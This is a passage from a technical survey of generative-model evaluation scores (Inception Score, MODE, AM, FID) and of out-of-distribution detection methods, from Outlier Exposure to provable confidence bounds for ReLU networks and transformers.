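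The score also measures diversity only between classes. As Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, a generator that produced one good image per class would get the maximum score. They propose training a new classifier on generated images alone and testing it on real ones. This exposes missing variety because a classifier learns little from many copies of the same image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the best classifier trained on generated images reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for one trained on real images.

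### Unequal classes and the MODE score

The marginal entropy is highest when all classes are equally common, which is the wrong target if the real classes are not. Suppose 90% of real images show cats and 10% show dogs, and the classifier identifies both with certainty. The real images have a marginal entropy of 0.325 and score exp(0.325) = 1.38. A generator that produces equal numbers of cats and dogs scores 2, although its images show dogs five times as often as the real ones do.

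Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the MODE score, which brings in the class distribution of the training data, t:

log MODE = mean KL(p(x) ‖ t) − KL(p̄ ‖ t)

The second term appears to penalise a generator whose classes differ from those in the training data. But Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, prove that the MODE score always equals the Inception Score. Each KL divergence splits into an entropy and a term containing t:

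mean KL(p(x) ‖ t) = −mean H[p(x)] − Σₖ p̄ₖ log tₖ

KL(p̄ ‖ t) = −H[p̄] − Σₖ p̄ₖ log tₖ

The terms containing t are identical because log tₖ does not depend on the image. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels them and leaves H[p̄] − mean H[p(x)], the logarithm of the Inception Score. For the generator with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the two divergences are 1.204 and 0.511. They differ by 0.693, or log 2, so the MODE score is 2, as before.

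A generator that collapses to a single image has an Inception Score of 1, the minimum, because the individual predictions and the marginal distribution have the same entropy. Che and colleagues had also argued for a new score on the mistaken grounds that such a generator could have a perfect Inception Score if the image was very bad. They wrote that the individual predictions could have high entropy and the marginal distribution low entropy.

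The AM Score of Zhou, Cai and colleagues does take the training classes into account:

AM = KL(t ‖ p̄) + mean H[p(x)]

Lower scores are better, and the minimum is zero. In the cats and dogs example, the real images score 0 and the generator with equal numbers scores 0.368, so the ranking is now correct. Zhou, Cai and colleagues also replace Inception with a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator. On real CIFAR-10 photographs, 99.6% of such a classifier's predictions had an entropy below 0.05, so high entropy is a more meaningful sign of a bad image than it is with Inception.

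The AM Score corrects the class balance but not the more basic fault. In Barratt and Sharma's example, the generator that outputs only plus and minus infinity has the right class balance and gets completely confident predictions from the classifier, so its AM Score is a perfect 0, while numbers distributed exactly like the real data get a worse score of 0.49.

### What image-generation research uses now

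By 2026 the main measure on academic benchmarks was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, call the de facto metric. It still uses Inception, but takes activations from inside the network instead of class probabilities, and compares generated images with real ones. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations, with r for real and g for generated,

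FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower distance is better. For single numbers, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that outputs only −100 and 100 would have a distance of about 9,657 from Barratt and Sharma's real data, so this comparison penalizes the trick that inflates the Inception Score.

FID also has faults. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 relative to the training photographs. Their generator scored better, at 0.72, even though people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, lowered a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 by adding one fixed pattern of visible noise to its images. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the distance for generated images by the distance for real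 validation photographs, then averaging this ratio over several networks. With six networks, their best result was 1.89, where real photographs would get 1. Class balance also remains a problem. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID depends on how closely the generated classes match ImageNet's, which can make it misleading on datasets such as human faces.

Papers still report the Inception Score as a secondary metric. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) reports it alongside FID for 50,000 images, 50 from each ImageNet class. Because the experimenters choose to generate the same number of images for each class, the marginal entropy is largely fixed in advance, and the score mostly reflects Inception's confidence.

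Evaluation of text-to-image generators has moved further away from both measures. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes tests in which AI models judge separate abilities, such as counting objects and rendering text, and public sites where people vote between pairs of images. Researchers also train models to predict human preferences, but *Guidance Matters* (2026) finds that these models tend to score brightly coloured images higher, so a generator can raise its score by increasing saturation.

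## Training a labelled classifier to be undecided on outliers

CatGAN trained its classifier to be confident on real images and uncertain on generated ones, to make up for missing labels. Lee and colleagues used the same contrast with a classifier that has a label for every training image. The extra training is meant to lower the classifier's confidence on outliers, so that a simple confidence threshold can detect them.

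### The confidence loss

Training minimises the *confidence loss*:

mean of −log p(correct class) over labelled inputs + β × mean of KL(u ‖ p) over outliers

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, p is the classifier's prediction for an outlier, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The loss needs no balance term because the labels already determine how often each class should occur.

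CatGAN trains its discriminator to raise the entropy of its predictions on generated images, which amounts to a penalty of log K − H(p). Both penalties are zero for a uniform prediction, but they have very different effects on confident predictions. The last two columns below show how fast each penalty falls as the top class's logit falls, and so how strongly training corrects that logit.

| Prediction for an outlier, ten classes | Entropy | log 10 − entropy | KL(u ‖ p) | Correction, entropy | Correction, KL |
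|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every class | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 on one class, 0.01 on each other | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 0.9991 on one class, 0.0001 on each other | 0.009 | 2.29 | 5.99 | 0.008 | 0.90 |

The bounded entropy penalty hardly corrects a classifier that is almost certain about an outlier, while the unbounded KL penalty corrects the most confident predictions most strongly. The two also differ when a prediction rules out a single class. If one class gets a probability of one in a million and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.20, close to the maximum, but the KL penalty is 1.06.

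### Outliers at the edge of the data

The loss requires outliers, and nobody can sample every kind. Lee and colleagues argue that outliers close to the training data are the most useful. They illustrate this with two classes of points inside a 100 × 100 square. When they drew 100 training outliers from the whole square, the classifier was still overconfident in areas near the labelled points. When they drew 100 from a central 40 × 40 square, the classifier was confident only around the labelled points and undecided everywhere else, including the outer area where it had seen no outliers.

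For images, they trained a generator to produce such outliers. Its objective adds one term to that of an ordinary GAN:

β × mean of KL(u ‖ p(G(z))) + mean of log D(x) + mean of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here p(G(z)) is the classifier's prediction for a generated image, and D is a separate discriminator that estimates whether an image is real. The generator minimises the expression above. The KL term pushes it towards images that leave the classifier undecided, and the GAN terms push it towards images that resemble the training data. Images at the edge of the training data are a compromise between the two. CatGAN instead trains its generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies confidently.

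Training repeats three steps, each on a small random batch:

1. Adjust the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones.
2. Adjust the generator to make its images look more real to the discriminator and leave the classifier less decided.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower its cross-entropy on labelled images and its KL penalty on newly generated images.

The classifier and the generator both lower the KL term, so they cooperate on it instead of competing as CatGAN's two networks do. The discriminator's step raises the joint objective. Lee and colleagues overlook this when they state that the procedure must converge because it steadily lowers that objective.

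The approach also assumes that a classifier's confidence roughly tracks how common an image is in the training data, an assumption Lee and colleagues relate to the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma's example of plus and minus infinity shows how this assumption can fail. If the classifier is confident in some region far from the data, nothing in training moves the generator there, so the method relies on uncertainty at the edge of the data spreading outwards.

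### One kind of outlier does not stand for the rest

The main experiments used VGGNet, a 13-layer image classifier, on the house numbers of SVHN and the photographs of CIFAR-10. The detector accepted an image if the classifier's confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that 95% of in-distribution test images were accepted. The table gives the percentage of outliers it rejected. In the fourth column, the SVHN classifier was trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and the CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images.

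| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers from one dataset | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used in training) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used in training) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

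A detector that guessed at random would catch 5%. Training on house numbers from SVHN made the CIFAR-10 classifier almost perfect at detecting house numbers but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar objects and scenes. This is probably because house numbers look much alike, so the classifier can learn to recognise them without learning anything general about outliers. A test on SVHN alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Giving outliers a class of their own did even worse, catching 99.6% of SVHN images but no TinyImageNet images. Training the SVHN classifier on CIFAR-10's varied photographs as outliers prepared it for every collection in the table.

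Training on generated outliers roughly tripled the share of TinyImageNet and LSUN images that the CIFAR-10 classifier detected as outliers, though the classifier still missed most of them. Adding a reward for varied generated images raised these shares to 44.8% and 49.1%, but lowered the share for SVHN to 13.2%. An ordinary GAN, trained to imitate the data, also produced useful outliers in some cases, but the edge-seeking generator did better in all of them.

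These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in deployment, because Lee and colleagues chose β, the batch size and the learning rate separately for each outlier collection, using 1,000 images from it, and reported the best test result. A deployed classifier has one set of weights and must handle outliers that nobody has sampled. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the published code with its default settings and one model for all outliers. On CIFAR-10, a detector set to catch 95% of outliers wrongly flagged 32.3% of familiar images after ordinary training and 37.3% after training with the generator. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6% and 66.2%.

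### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generator with a large collection of real data, a method they named *Outlier Exposure*. For a classifier, the loss is

mean of −log p(correct class) over labelled inputs + λ × mean of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ over outliers

The second term is the cross-entropy between the flat distribution and the prediction. It equals KL(u ‖ p) plus the constant log K, so for the same outliers and weight it trains a classifier exactly as the confidence loss does. The difference is the source of the outliers, which were web photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection for classifiers of small images and Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets, and chose λ without using any of the test outliers. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, then fine-tuned already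 trained image classifiers for ten passes through the data, or five for the scene collection Places365.

The next table gives the share of familiar inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of image outliers or 90% of text outliers. Each figure is an average over many outlier collections.

| Familiar data | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
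| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The SVHN classifier learned to detect emojis although its training outliers were natural photographs, so training and test outliers do not have to be similar. But the averages obscure how little the training helped with some outliers that resemble the familiar data. The CIFAR-100 classifier's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 images fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. The rate stayed at about 87% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested on 69 other kinds.

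The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 photographs instead of the full web collection made almost no difference. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% on a summary of precision across thresholds when its training outliers came from only ten CIFAR-100 classes. It scored 85.1% with 30 classes, and adding more classes helped little. Familiar images with added noise failed as training outliers because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

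The penalty that trains the classifier to give flat predictions on outliers can also serve as the detection score. Unlike confidence, which uses only the top class, it takes every class into account. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, switching from confidence to this score cut the false-alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5% without further training.

A more recent measurement is less favourable on larger images. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, tested Outlier Exposure on *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for comparing detectors. The figures are the percentages of outliers caught by a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

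| Familiar data | Near outliers, ordinary training | Near outliers, Outlier Exposure | Far outliers, ordinary training | Far outliers, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.2 | 69.3 | 41.3 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 |

The large gains on near outliers for the two CIFAR datasets may overstate the method's benefit, because the training outliers and one of the two near test collections both came from Tiny ImageNet. Their classes did not overlap, but the shared source could still have made the test easier. On ImageNet-200, where the training outliers were photographs from ImageNet's other 800 classes, the method achieved very little.

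Wan and colleagues blame the flat target. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and a flat target trains the classifier to ignore this resemblance. They instead use the classifier's own prediction as the target, softened by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. If a school bus gets logits of 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for truck, the prediction is 94% truck, and a temperature of 4 turns it into a target of 20% cat, 26% dog and 54% truck. With this change, the share of far outliers caught on CIFAR-100 rose from 45.2% to 53.9%. On ImageNet-200, the gains were about two percentage points for both near and far outliers.

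### Outliers from diffusion models

Real outlier collections take work to gather and clean, so researchers returned to generated ones once image generators had improved. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, a 2023 method built on a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. Dream-OOD represents the training images as points in a space where points can also serve as text prompts for the diffusion model. It then samples points that are improbable for the training data and turns them into photorealistic images.

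Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer the diffusion model directly. Generation starts from a prompt for a familiar class, such as "hen". At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes how unfamiliar it is to the classifier, and shifts the image in the direction that makes it more unfamiliar. One measure of unfamiliarity is the distance to the nearest training images in the classifier's internal features. The other is the *energy*:

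E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 have an energy of 7.59, although softmax gives the top class a probability of 67% in both cases. Unlike the confidence loss, the energy loss trains the classifier to give familiar images and outliers different energies, without requiring a flat prediction on outliers.

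In *Beyond Empirical Support*, Sun and Liu (2026) proposed SBOG, which picks training images with few close neighbours in feature space, adds random changes, and keeps candidates that lie even further from the data but still match their class. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, then turns these candidates into pictures. Among the top 250 candidates, the class-matching filter raised the share that stayed with the intended class from 38% to 82%.

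The following results are for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over four outlier collections:

| Source of training outliers | Outliers caught when 95% of familiar images are accepted |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 51.3% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 14.6% |
| Dream-OOD | 61.2% |
| GOOD, energy score | 69.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | 82.3% |
| SBOG, best version | 85.3% |

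Training on outliers from the older GAN worked much worse than training without outliers. Training on GOOD's images raised detection by 18 percentage points with the score held fixed. The other 13 points came from a new score that combines energy with feature distance. The score weights the two by comparing the distances across the whole test set with those of familiar images, so the weight can change with the share of outliers in that set. A system that scores inputs one at a time, or faces a different share of outliers, may not get the same benefit.

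Synthetic outliers are also used outside image classification. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to add unknown objects to the training data for street-scene detectors.

### Outliers written by a language model

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to write outliers for text classifiers (*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*). For outliers from a distant domain, such as mathematics problems, the model wrote a few examples, then used them as a guide for more. For outliers from the same domain, the prompt contained familiar examples. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, with two ordinary classes and a third for outliers. The table again gives the percentage of outliers caught when the classifier accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

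| Classifier | Outliers | Ordinary training, confidence score | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mathematics problems | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset | 7.2 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 1.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 10.3 | 44.2 | 78.0 |
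| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 6.6 | 33.6 | 49.4 |

Synthetic text worked as well as real text for distant outliers, but clearly worse for other kinds of harm. The perfect scores were also obtained under favourable conditions, because Abbas and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pairing, using synthetic text to stand in for that kind of outlier. Such a score may be a poor guide to performance on other outliers, as the CIFAR-10 classifier that learned only about house numbers shows.

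### The cost on familiar data

A classifier that has learned to be undecided on outliers could also become undecided, or wrong, on familiar inputs. Most studies measure this cost as accuracy on familiar test data:

| Study | Familiar data | Training outliers | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | SVHN | GAN | 93.82% | 93.81% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | GAN | 80.14% | 81.39% |
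| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Web photographs | 94.84% | 94.73% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Real photographs | 95.06% | 94.63% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Real photographs | 77.25% | 76.84% |
| Wan and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | Real photographs | 86.37% | 85.78% |
| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | Diffusion model | 87.64% | 87.16% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Unethical behaviour | Language model, sexual content, drugs and weapons | 83.54% | 68.91% |

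Training on outliers usually lowers accuracy on images by about half a percentage point or less. Wan and colleagues measured drops on the two CIFAR datasets that were no larger than the combined spread between training runs, but the drop on ImageNet-200 was clearly larger. The softened target removed that drop, with an accuracy of 86.49%. Training with outliers from the start, instead of adding them at the end, takes longer but improved accuracy from 94.84% to 95.74% in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

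Poorly chosen or very difficult outliers can reduce accuracy far more. The older GAN reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 79.52%. On ImageNet-200, a variant of Outlier Exposure that makes its outliers harder reduced accuracy to 79.87%. Synthetic outliers very similar to the familiar data reduced the text classifier's accuracy by almost 15 points. Real outliers of the same kind also reduced its accuracy, to 73.52%, so only part of that loss is due to the text being synthetic. In GOOD, a larger penalty weight caught more outliers but gradually lowered accuracy.

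Accuracy alone doesn't show whether confidence on familiar inputs has become less reliable, since a classifier can keep the same top class while its probability changes. Lee and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.146 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.053 to 0.051 on SVHN, so in their experiments stated confidence matched accuracy better than before. The accuracy and calibration checks both used test images from the same source as the training data. Accuracy can fall much more when familiar classes change in appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on such images by over 10%.

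## Why confidence rises far from the training data

The confidence loss and Outlier Exposure lower a classifier's confidence on the outliers in its training set, but they do not control its confidence on inputs much further away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in a very common type of neural network, confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line that leads away from the data.

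### The steepest logit wins

The theorem covers networks built with the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is piecewise linear because its graph has two straight pieces. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling are also linear or piecewise linear. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

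The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it:

1. The path αx cannot return to a region it has left, because each region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the path ends in one that extends to infinity.
2. In this last region, each logit has a constant slope along the path. If one slope is larger than all the others, that logit's lead grows without limit.
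3. Softmax probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

Suppose the logits of two classes are 2x and x. The first class then has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.993 at x = 5.

The theorem assumes that no two logits have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, because two slopes are unlikely to match exactly unless training makes them equal. The theorem applies to almost any line, excluding only the rare directions in which the steepest slopes tie.

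Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out. Dividing the logits by 10 moves the point where confidence reaches 0.993 from x = 5 to x = 50. Using entropy instead does not help either, since it falls to zero as confidence approaches 1. Not all classifiers have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. All the bumps fade to zero far from the data, so the prediction becomes flat.

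### Noise images with the brightness turned up

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move infinitely far from the data and the theorem does not directly apply. Hein and colleagues tested whether its construction works anyway by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN.

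Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the permitted maximum. When Hein and colleagues moved these values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets. With a factor of 8, about seven in eight of the random values end up at the maximum, so the images are valid but mostly white and look nothing like the training data.

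### Outliers near the data do not fix the slopes far away

The theorem holds whatever data the network was trained on, even if that data includes outliers. Suppose training makes the network's two logits equal at an outlier, x = 3, but the gap between them grows by 0.1 per unit of x beyond it. Confidence is then 0.5 at the outlier and 0.993 at x = 53.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested for this effect in two dimensions. They drew two classes of points from round normal distributions centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and placed the training outliers close around them. The test outliers came from the whole square between −50 and 50 on each axis. After training with the confidence loss, the classifier was highly confident about many points far from the data. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions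 gave similar results. Sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had the same problem to a lesser degree. When the training outliers covered the whole square, the classifier could tell the test outliers from points from the two classes.

Lee and colleagues had got a better result in a similar square, where outliers from a central area were enough to keep confidence low in the outer area. Both outcomes are compatible with the theorem, which doesn't specify how far from the training data confidence has to rise.

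Vernekar and colleagues also questioned whether a generator can find the edge of the data. In Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, the classifier had already trained on outliers close to the data, so it could guide the generator to them. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the classifier and generator together from the start, the generated points covered only part of the edge and lacked variety, even after much tuning. Vernekar and colleagues expect the task to be harder in higher dimensions.

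### A separate class for outliers

Vernekar and colleagues recommend giving outliers their own *reject class*. Far from the data, the classifier still assigns near certainty to some class, but this is harmless if that class is always the reject class. In their test, training on outliers near the edge was enough for the classifier to reject the test outliers across the square. They have not proved that the reject class will have the steepest slope in every unbounded region.

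In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with house numbers as training outliers, a reject class did worse than the confidence loss, which they attribute to the reject class overfitting to those outliers. For example, the reject class detected none of the random noise images, but the confidence loss detected only 3.3% of them, so the comparison gives little reason to use either method.

The outliers in that experiment were real images of house numbers, which are unlikely to surround CIFAR-10's varied photographs. Vernekar and colleagues raise a similar objection, suggesting that the outliers may have followed the edge of the training data poorly, but they mistakenly describe the outliers as generated.

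Training on more varied outliers makes the reject class much better on ordinary tests, but not reliably better on inputs far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) used 300,000 varied images as training outliers in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They tested on six ordinary outlier collections and two kinds of far-away input: random noise multiplied by 10,000, and random noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table gives the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five training runs.

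| Training | Ordinary outliers | Multiplied noise | Noise moved in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Reject class | 5.7% | 20% | 40% |
| Reject class with squared features | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |

The reject class averages 20% and 40%, with reported errors of 20 and 24.5 percentage points. Five runs would produce these figures if one run (for the 20%) or two runs (for the 40%) failed completely and the others detected perfectly. Which class scores highest far from the training data seems to depend on chance during training.

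The last row is Rashid and colleagues' own method, PreLoad, which removes this element of chance. If g₁, g₂, … are the features in the network's last hidden layer, the reject class gets the logit

z = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

A reject logit that is a sum of squares eventually exceeds the other logits, because they are linear in the features. For example, with ordinary logits of 2x and x and a reject logit of 0.1x², the first class still has a probability of 0.993 at x = 5. The reject class is as likely as the first class at x = 20 and almost certain at x = 30.

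Rashid and colleagues prove that, as an input moves ever further along a straight line, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 in any network with this extra logit. They also prove that in ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the reject class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. Neither result covers outliers that an attacker has altered, or outliers at ordinary distances, where detection depends on the outliers used in training.

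### ACET: searching for confident mistakes around noise

Confidence can also rise sharply within a short distance of an outlier. Hein and colleagues first trained classifiers to have low confidence on blurred noise images. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually restored high confidence. They therefore proposed *adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET), which minimises

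cross-entropy on labelled images + λ × mean over noise images z of [highest log confidence within 0.3 of z]

Finding the true maximum is too difficult, so each training step approximates it with 40 small changes to the noise image, each chosen to raise confidence. The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The test attack used 200 steps.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
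|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered by the attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET did not increase the error rate on CIFAR-10, but it did not improve results on photographs of unfamiliar objects either. It gives no guarantee, even around noise, because a better search may find a confident mistake that training missed. The theorem still applies far from the data. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

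### Provable limits on confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the classifier's output so that it becomes flat far from the data. They estimate two densities, d_in for familiar inputs and d_out for outliers, and use them to mix the network's prediction with the flat distribution:

p(y|x) = [p_net(y|x) × d_in(x) + λ × (1/K) × d_out(x)] / [d_in(x) + λ × d_out(x)]

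λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, set to 1. Each density is a mixture of 100 normal distributions, and those for outliers are at least twice as wide as those for familiar inputs. Far from the training data, the outlier density is therefore much larger. In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, each density is a single normal distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for outliers. Even if the network is completely certain everywhere, the combined confidence is 0.70 at x = 0, 0.38 at x = 2 and 0.104 at x = 4.

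The theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the classifier's confidence in any class cannot exceed a chosen value slightly above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A second result limits confidence throughout a ball around any chosen point. For ten-class classifiers, Meinke and Hein computed balls around 200 noise images within which their own classifier's confidence could not exceed 11%. In the same balls, their attack raised an Outlier Exposure classifier's confidence above the median for in-distribution images, and it did so for every noise image on all five datasets.

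Normal distributions describe photographs too crudely to give useful limits near realistic outliers. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) instead uses *interval bound propagation*, which lets every pixel vary by a small amount and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If two inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit with weights 2 and −1 must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The bounds on the last layer give an upper limit on confidence, and training lowers this limit on outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise the confidence of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier above 22.7%.

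The next table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images. "Attacked" uses the highest confidence an attack found by changing each pixel by at most 0.01, and "guaranteed" uses the computed upper limit on that confidence. The true worst case lies between the two.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
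| Two densities | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Interval bounds on 80% of training outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Interval bounds on all training outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee lowers performance on unaltered outliers. Some of the training outliers showed CIFAR-10's own classes, so enforcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on familiar images. ACET looks best under attack, but its attacked AUROC on the same pair of datasets was 4.0% when Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained it with a different network and different outliers and used a wider range of attacks (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*).

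Their own method, ProoD, leaves the main classifier free of interval bounds. A small separate network estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar, and the output is

p(y|x) = q(x) × p_net(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If interval bounds show that q cannot exceed 0.2 near some outlier, a ten-class classifier's confidence there cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the main network outputs. ProoD also limits confidence far from the training data. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, so as its features grow, q approaches zero and the predicted probability of each class approaches 1/K. The proof requires the features to grow along the chosen direction, as they did in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

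Training the small network with equal weight on both kinds of input amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are outliers, which makes q very low. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues therefore added 3 to the network's logit, which corresponds to assuming about one outlier in 21 inputs. This improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. The resulting classifier was 94.99% accurate, compared with 94.91% for Outlier Exposure. With house numbers as the outliers, its AUROC was 98.3% without an attack and at least 53.3% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.01. But Meinke and colleagues knew of no method, including ProoD, that could give a useful guarantee on the share of altered outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

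### Transformers and final normalisation

The theorem does not directly cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Standard transformers also apply *layer normalisation*, or a close variant, just before the output layer, which rescales each input's features to a limited size. Rashid and colleagues note that logits computed from such features are bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation, common in older image classifiers, does not bound the logits because it rescales with statistics from the training data.

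*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves the bound for transformers that predict a number. Only the final normalisation imposes it, because skip connections can carry arbitrarily large values past the earlier ones. In the paper's experiments, transformers estimated polynomials from examples, and their predictions levelled off at fixed values outside the training range. A model trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but its errors still grew sharply on unfamiliar polynomials.

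For a classifier, the same bound keeps the maximum confidence below 1, but the maximum can be too close to 1 to be a useful limit. With 768 features, layer normalisation without further scaling limits the feature vector's length to √768, or 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the classes' logits can differ by up to 13.9, which allows a confidence of 0.999999.

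## When the classes are not equally common

CatGAN's balance term rewards a classifier for using all its classes equally often, and the confidence loss trains it to give every class the same probability on outliers. Both treat the classes as equally common, but in practice they seldom are. For example, most medical scans show no tumour, and most messages to a chatbot are harmless.

### A 90 to 10 split

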